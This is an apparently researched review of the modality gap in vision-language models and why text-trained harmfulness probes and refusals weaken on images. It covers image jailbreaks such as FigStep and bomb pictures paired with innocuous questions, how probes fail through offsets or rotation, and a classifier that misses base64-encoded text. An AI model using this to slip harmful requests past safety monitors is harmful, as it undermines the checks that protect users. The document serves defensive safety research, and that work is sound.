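# The modality gap between image and text activations in vision-language models and its effect on harmfulness probes

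## Image tokens, text tokens and harmfulness probes

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text. Developers train these models to decline harmful requests, but the training works less well when the harmful content is in an image. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that refuses to answer "How to make a bomb?" but answers "How to make this product?" when shown a picture of a bomb. On the benchmark MM-SafetyBench, the attack success rate of the open model LLaVA-1.5-13B (the share of harmful requests that it answers harmfully) rose by 28.36% when images carried the harmful content instead of text.

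Newer models that reason before answering still show the difference. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) compared typed harmful instructions with the same kind of instruction written in an image, using 100 samples from the FigStep attack and adding a plain safety reminder to the prompt. Attack success rose from 0% with typed instructions to 51.5% with images in LLaVA-CoT, from 2% to 21% in MiMo-VL-7B-RL, and from 25.3% to 39.2% in R1-OneVision.

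Such figures measure how a model behaves but not why. The model may fail to detect that the picture shows something dangerous, or it may detect the danger and answer anyway. To distinguish these cases, researchers use a harmfulness probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state and scores how harmful the input is. They usually train the probe on text, because labelled harmful images are harder to collect. How well it then scores a request with an image depends on how the model represents text and images. Nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models, since a probe needs access to a model's internals.

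### From picture to activation

*Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) describes the three parts that most VLMs have. A vision encoder, already trained on images, cuts the picture into patches and turns them into vectors. A projector, often a two-layer network, converts those vectors to the size and format that the language model uses for word tokens. The language model then runs the same layers over a single sequence in which some positions hold pieces of the image and others hold pieces of text.

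The projector is trained first, with the encoder and the language model frozen. It learns from captioned images to make the language model assign high probability to the right caption. The projected image vectors can meet this objective without resembling word vectors. Further training on instructions follows, but the language model has usually had its safety training earlier, on text alone. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) write in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* that multimodal models typically inherit their safety from the language model, with little dedicated training on unsafe images.

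Qwen3-VL, a current open model, follows the same route, but images also enter it after the input. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the projector merges each two-by-two block of encoder features into a single image token. The model also takes three sets of features from intermediate levels of the encoder and adds them to the hidden states in the first three layers of the language model, a design known as DeepStack. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) recoloured one object in a photograph for only one of these entry points, then asked the model for the object's colour. In the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, recolouring at the input changed 65–74% of answers, while recolouring the features added inside the language model changed none. In a model with the original DeepStack design, recolouring at the input changed only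 5% of answers, while recolouring the features added later changed 63%. Measuring distance at the input can therefore miss most of the information a model uses to name a colour, and you can't tell from the architecture alone which models this applies to.

Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Gate*, reserve the term "natively multimodal" for models that are trained from scratch on images and text together, without a pretrained language model or a text-aligned encoder, and that can generate both. Their main example, Chameleon, turns a 512×512 image into 1,024 discrete tokens from a codebook of 8,192 (*MoMa*, 2024), so an image, like a sentence, becomes a sequence of entries from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) instead maps image patches to continuous embeddings through a single layer. An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native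 Multimodal Modeling*, use "native" more broadly. They include Qwen3-VL as a "mid-fusion" model and put Chameleon in a separate "early-fusion" class.

Serra and colleagues studied two native models, Chameleon and Emu3, and found that image and text activations stay in separate clusters from the first layer to the last, even though these models are trained on both from the start. In adapted models such as LLaVA, the two mix in the late layers. In Chameleon and Emu3, much of the visual information reaches the text through one token placed just after the image, and blocking attention to that token badly damages the model's ability to describe the picture. In LLaVA, the information flows from many image tokens at once. Natively multimodal models remain less common than adapted ones. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) notes that most multimodal models still rely on a separately pretrained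 encoder, and finds that models without any encoder trail on visual understanding even when the rest of the network grows by the same number of parameters.

### Probes and directions

At each layer, the language model holds a vector for each token, called its activation or hidden state. In a model of about 7 billion parameters, this vector has about 3,500 to 4,100 numbers. Across layers, the attention mechanism lets each position take in information from earlier positions. An image-token activation is the activation at a position that holds part of an image, and the last-token activation is the one at the final input position. Most safety probes read the last-token activation because it can include information from the whole request and the model starts its answer from there. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) gives the usual reason for using only activations from the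 prompt, which is that the probe then picks up what the model has computed about the input before any answer exists.

The last token in a request is normally text, even when the request includes an image, so a last-token probe does not read the image tokens directly. The image affects the probe's score only through information that attention has carried forward to the last token.

The standard probe is linear. For an activation h it computes

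score = w · h + b,

where w is a vector of learned weights and b is a constant. Scores above a threshold, usually zero, count as harmful. Training takes a few hundred labelled examples and running the probe takes one multiplication per input. Its simplicity has a consequence that Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, spells out: the probe registers only the part of h that lies along w. An activation can travel any distance at right angles to w and its score will not move.

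There are two common ways to get w. Logistic regression searches for the weights that best separate the labelled examples. The difference-of-means method averages the activations of harmful inputs, averages those of harmless inputs, and subtracts:

w = mean(h for harmful inputs) − mean(h for harmless inputs).

A difference-of-means probe takes the difference between the average harmful and average harmless activations as its harmfulness direction, ignoring how the activations spread around those averages. Logistic regression takes the spread into account, and can rely on directions along which the training examples barely vary. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, found that this hurt performance when they moved text probes from one model to another. On XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share the same alarming words, difference-of-means probes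 reached an AUROC of 0.97 and logistic regression 0.91. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful input scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Moving between models is a different problem from moving between text and images, so this result is at best a hint about which probe to prefer.

A good score on text also does not prove that a probe detects harm itself. Tsatsos compared probes with a classifier that saw only the characters of the prompt. On XSTest, the probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, against 0.73 for the classifier. But on a second set of prompts, the probes' AUROCs were 0.67 to 0.84, against 0.64, and they flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. This suggests that text probes respond partly to alarming wording, which "How to make this product?" does not contain.

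### Harmfulness and refusal

A model may refuse a request that its activations group with harmless ones, or answer one that they group with harmful ones. Early work tended to treat refusal and harmfulness as the same thing. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) found that one direction in activation space controls refusal in text models, and that suppressing it stops them from refusing. Other researchers then often used closeness to this direction to measure harmfulness.

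*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) tested that assumption by comparing activations at the last token of the user's own words with those at the last token of the whole input, which comes slightly later because chat models append fixed formatting tokens to each message. At the end of the user's words, activations cluster by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model answered is grouped with other harmful requests. At the end of the whole input, they cluster by whether the model answered or refused, so the same request is grouped with the harmless ones that the model answered.

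The clusters alone could mean that the model changed its assessment between the two positions. So the experimenters added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", although the same push makes the model refuse an ordinary request. The two directions therefore have different effects. *HARC* (2026) starts from the same separation and fine-tunes models to link the two directions again.

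*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* aims to probe harmfulness and reads the last prompt token after applying the chat format. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that refusal dominates at roughly that position, so a probe there may partly be detecting that the model is about to refuse.

The labels also affect what a probe measures. Zou and colleagues label inputs by content, as safe or unsafe. D'Incà and colleagues keep only the harmful prompts that the model refused and the harmless ones that it answered, which yields a refusal direction. For a model that refuses nearly every harmful text prompt, the two methods select almost the same examples and should give similar vectors. The difference matters when the model answers a harmful picture. A low score on a harmfulness direction would then suggest that the model failed to detect the harm, while a low score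 on the refusal direction shows only that it did not refuse.

### Three quantities called the modality gap

The phrase "modality gap" comes from research on contrastive models such as OpenAI's CLIP. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and its training rewards high similarity between a picture and its own caption and low similarity between a picture and other captions. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed that, despite this training, images and captions occupy completely separate regions of the embedding space. The paper defines the gap as the average image embedding minus the average text embedding. In CLIP, whose embeddings all have length 1, the gap has length 0.82.

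In their explanation, the gap begins before training. A network with random weights confines its outputs to a narrow cone, and two networks with different random weights produce different cones. Contrastive training then preserves the separation. Others have since attributed the gap to the training data or to inherent differences between pictures and text. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) reviews these explanations and the mixed evidence on whether the gap does any damage.

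Researchers took the term "modality gap" from work on contrastive models and applied it to models that generate text about images, though the language models in these systems are not trained with a contrastive loss. They use the term for at least three different quantities.

One measure of the modality gap is the distance between image and text embeddings where projected image tokens enter the language model. Yang and colleagues found that in a version of LLaVA this distance was more than 30 times the distance among text embeddings. Straight-line distance depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as the angle between them, so a large ratio need not mean that image tokens point in an unusual direction.

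The modality gap can also mean the distance between image-token and text-token activations inside the network, which researchers can measure at every layer. Serra and colleagues measured it using the cosine of the angle between the two, which ignores the activations' length. Yang and colleagues also report the Modality Integration Rate, which rescales activations by the typical length of text tokens, compares the means and covariances of the two groups at each layer, and adds up the differences into one number for the whole model.

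The remaining quantity is the displacement of the last-token activation when the input changes from text to an image. Both measurements come from the same token position. Zou and colleagues replaced each image with a caption to get a text version of the same request, averaged the last-token activations over each set, and subtracted the text average from the image average. They call the difference the modality-induced shift. A caption never captures everything in an image, so the shift includes the effects of both the change in format and any lost content.

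Only the displacement directly affects a last-token probe. If replacing text with an image moves the last token's activation by a vector d, the probe's score changes by exactly w · d, where w is the probe's weight vector. This change may be close to zero even when the gap at the input is large, because later layers may remove most of the gap or d may be orthogonal to w. A small displacement along w can be enough to change the probe's classification. A large gap between image and text tokens is therefore not enough to show that a text probe will fail.

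*TokenSwap* (2026) uses "modality gap" in a fourth way, to mean the accuracy lost on ordinary tasks when pictures replace words in the question. The loss is 13.5 percentage points with one picture and around 20 with several. This drop in performance could have any of the causes above or none of them.

### How a text probe can fail on images

Suppose a text-trained probe gives harmless typed requests an average score of −2 and harmful ones an average of +2. Scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, half of all requests are harmful, and the threshold is 0. These numbers, and those in the table, are invented for illustration. The probe classifies about 98% of typed requests correctly, with an AUROC of about 0.998. When the same requests arrive with images in place of text, three things can go wrong.

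| Case (invented numbers) | Mean score, harmless / harmful | Accuracy at threshold 0 | Best accuracy at any threshold | AUROC | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed requests | −2 / +2 | 98% | 98% | 0.998 | none needed |
| Offset | −5 / −1 | 58% | 98% | 0.998 | move the threshold or re-centre |
| Shrinkage | −0.5 / +0.5 | 69% | 69% | 0.76 | find more signal, or change the model |
| Different direction | 0 / 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | retrain the probe on images |

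With an offset, the image lowers every score by 3, whatever it shows, so the probe catches only about 16% of harmful requests. Harmful inputs still score 4 points above harmless ones on average, and the ranking and AUROC don't change. An offset of +3 would instead make the probe flag about 84% of harmless images. Moving the threshold to −3 fully corrects for the −3 offset and requires no harmful images. If harmless images average −5 with a standard deviation of 1, a threshold two standard deviations above that average is −3. Alpman and Altun recommend this kind of calibration on harmless inputs from the setting where the probe will run. Re-centring, which subtracts the average activation of neutral images, has the same aim and suits cases where the model's later layers need to receive the activation without the offset.

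With shrinkage, the two groups move towards each other while their spread stays the same. Accuracy falls to 69% and AUROC to about 0.76. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because the midpoint between the groups is already the best place for it. If the spread shrank in proportion, neither measure would fall. A probe at another layer, or one trained on images, may recover the signal. But if the model has failed to recognise what the picture shows, no probe can recover it, and the problem has to be fixed in the model's training.

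In the last case the model represents harm in images, but along a direction perpendicular to w. Harmful and harmless images then get the same average score, and the probe does no better than chance (AUROC 0.5). Operators of a monitor that relied on this probe might wrongly conclude that the model does not represent the harm at all. Re-centring would not help, because the two groups of images are not separated along w, but a new probe trained on labelled images could do as well as the original does on text.

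A change of direction can affect the old probe in the same way as shrinkage. Tsatsos shows that for two equally round clouds of points, rotating the harmfulness direction by an angle θ leaves the old probe with cos θ times the original separation. A rotation of 30 degrees keeps 87% of the separation, which would still give about 96% accuracy in the invented example. A rotation of about 75 degrees keeps a quarter, which gives the same result as the shrinkage row. In practice, probes do seem to keep working after moderate rotations. When developers distilled a reasoning model's outputs into four base models, the harmfulness direction rotated by 30 to 35 degrees, and the old probe's AUROC on XSTest changed by at most 0.011.

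Two measurements separate the cases. If the text probe keeps its AUROC on images but loses accuracy at its old threshold, the problem is an offset. If AUROC also drops, the next step is to train a new probe on images at the same layer and token. Good performance from the new probe suggests that images encode harmfulness along a different direction, while poor performance suggests that the signal is weak there, at least in linear form.

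AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can miss an offset in a probe's scores. An offset can also lower accuracy enough that the probe appears unable to distinguish harmful from harmless inputs, if accuracy is the only measure reported. Offsets occur even between two sets of text. A threshold that Tsatsos set to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught between 19% and 34% of toxic prompts from another benchmark. Zou and colleagues report that a text-trained probe's accuracy falls from about 90% on text to about 60% on requests with images, but that drop alone is compatible with any of the three failures.

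## Harmful images compared with their own captions in early models

In October 2024, Xu, Pang and colleagues made one of the earliest attempts to explain lost refusals by the modality gap. In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, they argued that refusal starts in particular layers of the language model, and that image activations at those layers are too unlike the activations of equivalent text to trigger it. Their evidence comes from tests of three open models that newer ones have since replaced (LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL-Chat), along with the text-only model each was built from (Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, Vicuna-7B-v1.5 and Qwen-7B-Chat, respectively).

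The matched pairs consist of 20,531 images from public datasets, each with a caption written by the VLM LLaVA-NeXT. The images fall into seven categories: guns, knives, alcohol, cigarettes, insulting gestures, bloody scenes and pornography. A model received either the image or its caption, with an instruction to describe the toxic content. Another language model, LLaMA-2-7B, then judged whether the reply was toxic. The "defence success rate" is the share of inputs that did not lead to a toxic reply. The table gives this rate for guns and the unweighted average over all seven categories.

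| Model | Guns: caption, text-only base model | Guns: caption, VLM | Guns: image, VLM | All categories: caption, VLM | All categories: image, VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 52.46% | 51.94% | 1.95% | 33.0% | 0.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 39.45% | 39.27% | 0.75% | 22.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 86.42% | 86.90% | 5.72% | 74.6% | 4.6% |

On captions, each VLM scores almost the same as the text-only model it came from. This rules out one simple explanation, that training on images erased the safety training for text. On images, the defence rate falls to nearly zero in all three models. But LLaVA and InstructBLIP already gave toxic replies to at least two thirds of the captions, so their rates had little room to fall. Only Qwen-VL-Chat had a strong defence on text, and it did not carry over to images.

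### What the captions and the task add

The experiment treats each image and its caption as the same content in two formats, but whether that holds depends on the pictures, and many of them are mild. More than half come from *A Benchmark Dataset for Harmful Object Detection* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which was collected to train filters for online platforms, mostly from stock-photo and photo-sharing sites. Its guidelines counted any recognisable bottle of alcohol, any pack of cigarettes and any knife, including kitchen knives. A platform might want to hide such pictures from children, but describing a kitchen knife isn't dangerous in the way that explaining how to build a bomb shown in a photograph is. A low defence rate on these images is therefore weak evidence of a safety failure.

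Qwen-VL-Chat and LLaVA also have higher defence rates on captions of knife pictures than on captions of bloody ones. Qwen-VL-Chat's rates are 88.73% and 33.86%, and LLaVA's are 43.06% and 11.72%. One would expect the reverse if the models were reacting to how harmful the content was. One possible reason is that a reply saying that a caption contains nothing toxic would count as a successful defence, just like a refusal.

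The measured attack success rate can depend heavily on the choice of judge. *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues, 2024), whose judging method Xu and colleagues say they followed, reports that on one set of harmful text prompts, LLaVA-1.5-7B had an attack success rate of 16% according to LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, and 48% according to a method that looks for set phrases in the reply.

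The instruction to describe something probably lowered the defence rates on text too. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that Vicuna-7B-v1.5 complied with 11% of openly malicious requests. Yet the same model, which is the one inside InstructBLIP, had an average defence rate of only about 24% on the captions. It apparently refuses most requests for harmful help but doesn't treat a request to describe a caption as one. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 complied with 48% of the malicious requests, so its safety training was weak to start with.

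Captioning models also differ in how often they describe toxic images in toxic language. In *ToViLaG*, the source of the bloody and pornographic images, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2023) ran several captioning models on 21,559 toxic images, sampled ten captions for each image, and scored the captions with a toxicity classifier. The share of images with at least one toxic caption was 11.57% for GIT, 29.25% for the original LLaVA, 32.51% for BLIP, and 40.41% for one version of BLIP-2. Wang and colleagues therefore used GIT when they wanted harmless captions for toxic pictures and BLIP when they wanted toxic ones.

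The comparison depends on what the caption says. A caption may state a harm that the picture only shows, and a text model may react to the wording. Tsatsos found that text probes respond partly to alarming wording. In that case, the comparison overstates the effect of the format. A caption may also omit the harm, which would lower the defence rate on text and make the effect look smaller than it is. Xu and colleagues' results don't show how much of the difference comes from the captions and how much from the image format.

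However, the confound cannot explain every difference between text and images. *Safe in Its Own Words* compared typed instructions with drawn ones. Both formats contained the harmful words and no captioning model was involved, but attacks still succeeded more often with images. This is evidence of a gap in behaviour, but it does not show what causes the gap.

### Finding the layers where refusal begins

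Xu and colleagues next looked for where in the network a refusal starts to form. A language model chooses its next word by multiplying the final layer's last-token activation by a matrix, which gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. Multiplying the activation of any earlier layer by the same matrix gives a rough guess at what the model would answer if it stopped there. Researchers often call this technique the logit lens.

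The method has four steps:

1. Give the VLM a harmful text, with a prompt telling it to reply "Sorry but I cannot..." if the input is toxic.
2. At each layer j, project the last-token activation onto the vocabulary to get a probability P_j(x) for every word x.
3. Compare each layer with the one before it by computing D_j(x) = log [P_j(x) / P_{j−1}(x)].
4. Find the earliest layer at which the word with the largest D_j is an apology, such as "sorry" or "apologize".

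The method looks for the word whose probability grows by the largest factor, even if another word is more likely. Suppose that from one layer to the next "sorry" goes from a probability of one in a million to one in a thousand, while "The" goes from 10% to 50%. "The" is still far more likely, but "sorry" has grown a thousandfold and "The" only fivefold, so the method marks this layer. This makes the method sensitive to early signs of a refusal, but it could also pick up large relative changes in words that are still very unlikely.

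They applied this to texts that the VLM had refused, and defined the band where refusal starts as the range from the lowest to the highest layer found. They also had GPT-4o mark the toxic words in each text, and found that the share of the last token's attention going to those words peaked in the same band.

The researchers tested whether this attention matters by masking attention to the toxic words in one group of about five layers at a time and measuring the defence rate again. In all three models, masking inside the band lowered the rate more than masking elsewhere. This is good evidence that refusal of harmful text depends on attention to the harmful words at those layers. Because the test is an intervention, the evidence doesn't rest on correlation alone, and it doesn't depend on the vocabulary projection used to pick the layers.

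Still, the prompt supplies the word "Sorry", so the method may partly find where the model follows an instruction to apologise. A model that refuses with different wording, or without such a prompt, might do so at different layers. The masking test reduces this concern but does not remove it, particularly if it used the same prompt.

A model may detect harm in different layers from those where refusal starts. Zhou and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the last-token activations of text models, including members of the Mistral and Vicuna families. After the first few layers, the classifiers distinguished malicious requests from normal ones with more than 95% accuracy, and they worked equally well on base models without safety training. But when Zhou and colleagues projected the activations of Llama-2-7B-chat onto the vocabulary, words with a clear positive or negative tone appeared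 only around layers 16 to 24 of 32. In their account, safety training links the early detection of harm to negative words in the middle layers, which later layers turn into a refusal. Text jailbreaks disrupted this link but left the early classification intact.

An image could do the same. The "sorry" words would then not appear even though the model had represented the harm internally, and a harmfulness probe at an earlier layer might still work.

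In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) later applied the vocabulary projection to requests with images. They collected about 20 words typical of refusals and, at each layer, measured the cosine similarity between the projected last-token activation and a vector marking those words. In LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B, layers 16 to 29 separated unsafe requests from safe ones better than the final layer did. As a check, they multiplied the weights of these layers by 1.1 and tested the model on harmless images paired with harmless requests that contained alarming words. Refusals rose from 33 to 47. The word list includes "dangerous", "illegal" and "criminal" as well as "sorry", so the measure mixes recognition of harm with refusal.

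Jiang and colleagues found that this refusal signal was weaker and peaked later for jailbreaks that used generated images than for purely textual ones. That fits Xu and colleagues' account, in which an image interferes with the layers that start a refusal. But when Jiang and colleagues paired direct harmful requests with a matching image, the signal stayed strong at every layer, so an image alone was not enough to suppress it. Indirect phrasing, which image jailbreaks usually also use, seems to have mattered as well.

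### Comparing images with captions at those layers

After finding the band of layers where refusal starts, Xu and colleagues measured how similarly the VLM represents an image and its caption. For each pair, they averaged the activations of all the image tokens into one vector and those of all the caption tokens into another, then computed the cosine similarity between the two at every layer. They compared this with the CLIP score, the cosine similarity between CLIP's own embeddings of the same image and caption. In the refusal band, the similarity inside the VLM was well below the CLIP score. They concluded that the layers responsible for refusal receive images in a form that does not convey their meaning as text would.

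The CLIP score is an odd benchmark for this because CLIP's training, unlike that of these VLMs, directly rewards a high cosine between an image and its caption. The two cosines also come from different vector spaces, so there is no reason to expect equal values to mean equal similarity of meaning. It would be better to compare images that the model refused with images that it described. If similarity to the caption triggers refusal, the refused images should have higher cosines. However, LLaVA and InstructBLIP had defence rates of about 1% on images, so there were few refused images to compare.

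Averaging over all tokens also loses detail. Ha and colleagues class 5,163 of their 10,631 images as hard cases, and one criterion is that the object spans less than a fifth of the picture's width and less than a fifth of its height, so it covers under 4% of the area. The average over all tokens in such an image will mostly reflect the background, so it may be far from the caption's average even if the tokens covering a gun encode "gun" well. The pooled cosine also doesn't measure how much of this information reaches the last token.

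*Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) uses a finer measure, comparing individual image tokens in Qwen2-VL with a set of directions built from unsafe keywords, separately for successful and failed jailbreaks. The two groups differed little in the shallow layers, but in deeper layers the image tokens of successful jailbreaks lost their similarity to the unsafe concepts. This result links the measurement to the model's behavior, which the pooled cosine does not, but the link is only a correlation.

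A rival explanation, from *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025), is that models pay too little attention to the risky regions of an image, which makes safe and unsafe requests hard to tell apart when their text is identical. Adding a safety prompt alone did not help separate them. Rewording the query to reflect what the image showed did help, and adding a safety prompt then increased the separation further. This would fit Xu and colleagues' masking test fairly well. If refusal of text depends on attention to the harmful words, refusal of images may fail because the model pays too little attention to the harmful patches, however closely those patches resemble text.

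### Adding the caption's activations to the image

The most direct evidence for the alignment account is an intervention that Xu and colleagues call safety mechanism reconstruction. At layer j, they average the activations of the caption's tokens and add the result to every image token:

new image-token activation = old image-token activation + mean(caption activations at layer j).

The next layer then receives the altered activations. The researchers did this in blocks of about five layers, as in the masking test, and measured the defence rate on toxic images. The rate rose in all three models, most of all when the block lay in the band where refusal starts. The recovery was partial, with the rate staying below 30% in every model, including Qwen-VL-Chat, which averages about 75% on captions.

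Xu and colleagues read this as a test of alignment, in which adding the caption's average forces the image towards the text. It does do that. But one can split the caption's average into two parts:

mean(caption activations) = average over text in general + what is specific to this caption.

Adding the general part makes an image's representation more like text without adding information about its content. Adding the specific part supplies information about the content, such as a gun or a bloody scene, in the form the model handles best. The intervention adds both, so the extra refusals may come from better alignment between image and text or simply from harmful text content added to the image tokens.

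The pattern across layers does not show whether misalignment or added text explains the effect. The masking test had already shown that the model reads harmful words mainly in the located band, so added text should also work best there. One control would shift the image tokens by the average difference between text and images, computed from harmless examples so that the shift carried no harmful content. If refusals returned, misalignment would be the likely cause. Re-centring rests on a similar idea. A second control would add the activations of a harmful caption to a harmless picture. If the model refused that too, the added text would be enough to explain much of the effect.

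### Training images to match their captions

Xu and colleagues also developed a training method, Text-Guided Alignment (TGA), based on their explanation. Ordinary training rewards a VLM only for the right output. TGA also rewards it for making an image's activations similar to those of its caption at every layer.

Each training image comes with two texts. One is a caption written by LLaVA-1.5-13B. The other is the closest match that a retrieval model finds in a collection of about 1.16 million texts. The VLM first processes the caption alone, with its weights held fixed, which yields a target vector C_j for each layer j. It then processes the retrieved text, the image and an instruction together, which yields an average vector R_j for the retrieved text and I_j for the image. The extra loss, summed over all N layers, is

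L_guide = Σ_j { −cos(I_j, C_j) + log[1 + exp(−(cos(I_j, C_j) − cos(R_j, C_j)))] }.

The term −cos(I_j, C_j) falls as the image moves closer to its caption. The logarithm penalises the model when the image is no closer to the caption than the retrieved text is. This penalty discourages the model from copying the retrieved text, which only partly matches the image. The full loss adds L_guide to the usual loss for predicting the answer.

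The model used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a CLIP image encoder and a two-layer projector. Training followed the LLaVA recipe, with 558,000 images for the projector alone and 665,000 for the whole model. It included no safety examples with images. The table compares the model's defence rates on toxic images with those of LLaVA-1.6, which has the same language model, and Unlearn-FigS, a safety method from Chakraborty and colleagues.

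| Image category | LLaVA-1.6 | Unlearn-FigS | TGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | 1.95% | 21.42% | 30.83% |
| Knives | 1.22% | 18.55% | 29.42% |
| Insulting gestures | 0.78% | 16.98% | 22.73% |
| Pornography | 1.05% | 8.76% | 20.65% |
| Alcohol | 0.25% | 14.31% | 17.92% |
| Cigarettes | 0.17% | 10.10% | 17.29% |
| Bloody scenes | 0.56% | 4.27% | 9.48% |

TGA achieved this gain without reducing general ability. Compared with a version of LLaVA-1.5 retrained on the same language model, it scored higher on science questions with images (71.7 vs. 67.9) and on MM-Vet, a test of mixed visual skills (34.6 vs. 32.9), and about the same on the other tests. The cosine similarity between images and their captions, which the training loss was designed to increase, also rose.

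TGA still gave toxic replies to 69% of gun pictures and more than 90% of bloody ones, partly because the language model defended against only about a third of the captions. Averaged over the seven categories, TGA's defense rate on images is about 63% of the language model's rate on captions, while LLaVA-1.6's is under 3% of it, so by this measure much of the safety on text carried over to images in TGA.

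It is less clear that aligning image and text activations made TGA safer. The retrieval collection contains about 5,000 toxic texts, generated by the text model Vicuna-13B, alongside more than a million mostly harmless captions. TGA normally retrieves a text at test time too, so a toxic picture may add a toxic text to the prompt, and the model could be refusing the text. Xu and colleagues tested this and found that giving LLaVA-1.5 the retrieved texts did not make it much safer, and that TGA without retrieved text was still safer than LLaVA-1.5. This is fairly good evidence that the training changed how the model handles images. It does not show whether the closer activations caused the change, since training altered every weight in the language model.

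The comparison with Unlearn-FigS makes TGA look somewhat better than it should, because Unlearn-FigS was not the best version that Chakraborty and colleagues made. They trained models to make harmful answers less likely and refusals more likely, while keeping ordinary answers the same. Unlearn-FigS was trained on images and text. On one set of image attacks, it cut the attack success rate against LLaVA-1.5-7B from 76% to 28%, whereas the version trained on text alone cut it to 8%.

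That text-only result also casts some doubt on the claim that images must align with text before safety can transfer. Chakraborty and colleagues froze the vision encoder and projector and trained the language model on text alone, with no loss that pulled image activations towards captions. The model still became much harder to attack with images. Changing the language model's weights could have brought image and text activations closer together as a side effect, but the model did not need explicit training for alignment.

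## The layers where image and text representations draw together

Xu and colleagues' explanation of lost refusals depends on the layer at which images become similar to text. If this happens only in later layers, the layers that trigger refusal could process a harmful image before its representation is in a form that activates them. Several experiments have since measured similarity, or signs of harm and refusal, at every layer, but they used different models and token positions, which limits how far their results can be combined.

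### Similarity rises with depth in adapted models

In December 2024, Serra and colleagues compared image-token and text-token activations on 10,000 captioned photographs of everyday scenes from Flickr30k. They picked the text position at random and reported the median cosine similarity at each layer. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which has 28 layers, the similarity rose from about 0.2 in the first layers to 0.5 in the last. It did not rise in the native models. Emu3 (32 layers) also started near 0.2 but fell to about 0, and both sizes of Chameleon (32 and 48 layers) stayed below 0.10.

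Three other adapted models, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U, behaved like LLaVA. Janus and VILA-U can generate images, so image generation alone does not keep image and text representations apart. Serra and colleagues suspect that the separation comes from a combination of image generation, training from scratch, and an image tokenizer that records local detail rather than meaning.

Because cosine similarity ignores the length of activations, they also ran a clustering algorithm that groups nearby activations without knowing which come from images. A homogeneity score then measures how well the clusters match the two formats:

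homogeneity = 1 − H(format | cluster) / H(format).

The entropy H measures uncertainty about whether an activation comes from an image or from text. The score is 1 if every cluster contains only one format, and 0 if knowing the cluster doesn't help predict the format. In LLaVA, the score fell from almost 1 to about 0.6 in the later layers, while in Chameleon and Emu3 it was 1 at every layer.

The gap in LLaVA narrows with depth but does not close, since a score of 0.6 still means that the formats are mostly separate. If there were equal numbers of image and text activations, and every cluster were mixed to the same degree, a score of 0.6 would mean that about 92% of each cluster came from one format.

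Neither measure shows that the activations for an image and its caption come to share a meaning. If a late layer added the same large vector to every activation, the cosine similarity between any image and any caption would rise, whether or not they matched. A better measure would compare matching pairs with mismatched ones.

### The U-Score and the classifier built on it

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, use such a measure to decide which layer a harmfulness classifier should read. They average the activations of all the tokens in an input to get one vector, I for an image and C for a caption. For N pairs, the Universality Score, or U-Score, of a layer is

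U = (1/N) Σ_i cos(I_i, C_i) − [1/(N(N−1))] Σ_{i≠j} cos(I_i, C_j).

The U-Score at a layer is the average similarity of an image to its own caption minus its average similarity to other images' captions. Suppose matching pairs have a cosine of 0.50 at one layer and mismatched pairs 0.45, while at another layer the values are 0.35 and 0.15. The raw cosine for matching pairs is higher at the first layer, but the U-Score is higher at the second (0.20 versus 0.05). *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) had already subtracted the same kind of baseline at each layer when comparing images with captions.

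Verma and colleagues computed the score for Molmo-7B, an open VLM with 28 layers, on the 517 examples of the MM-Vet v2 benchmark. The score was highest at layers 21 to 25 and peaked at layer 22. A layer gets a high score only if its activations carry specific content and encode that content similarly for images and text. The early layers probably encode it differently because the two kinds of token enter the network in different forms. The score may drop after layer 25 because the last layers compute the next-token prediction, and what follows an image patch has little to do with what follows a word in a caption.

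Molmo-7B also generated the captions, so they mention only what the model detected in each image. The matching pairs may therefore look more similar than they would with captions written by people. This would affect the height of the peak more than its position.

The classifier is a small neural network with two hidden layers that takes the averaged activation at layer 22 as input. It detected an average of 95.44% of harmful requests across six benchmarks that pair an image with a question, with rates from 89% on RTVLM to 100% on FigStep and Hades. It averaged 79.76% on five sets of harmful text drawn in images and disguised in various ways, detecting at least 98.8% on four of the sets but only 0.4% on the one that encoded the text in base64.

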